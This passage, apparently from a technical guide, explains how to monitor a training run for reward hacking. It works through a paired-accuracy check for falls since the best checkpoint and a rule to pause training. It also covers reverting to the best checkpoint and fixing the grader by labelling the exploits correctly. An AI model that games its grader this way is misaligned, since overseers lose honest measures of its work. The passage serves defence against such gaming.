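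For the last rule, suppose 30 of 400 questions have gone from right to wrong since the best check and 10 from wrong to right. The paired formula used earlier to compare graders gives a fall of 5 points, with a 95% interval of about ±3 points. The second set of questions matters because a run with many checks will produce some apparent falls by chance. In the legal run, a rule to pause after a 10-point fall would have paused training at step 45 of 476.

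After stopping, the developer can return to the checkpoint with the best labelled accuracy. That accuracy is probably a slight overestimate, so the checkpoint needs another test on unused questions. Before continuing training, the developer has to fix the grader, for example by adding the exploits to its training data with the correct labels. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.
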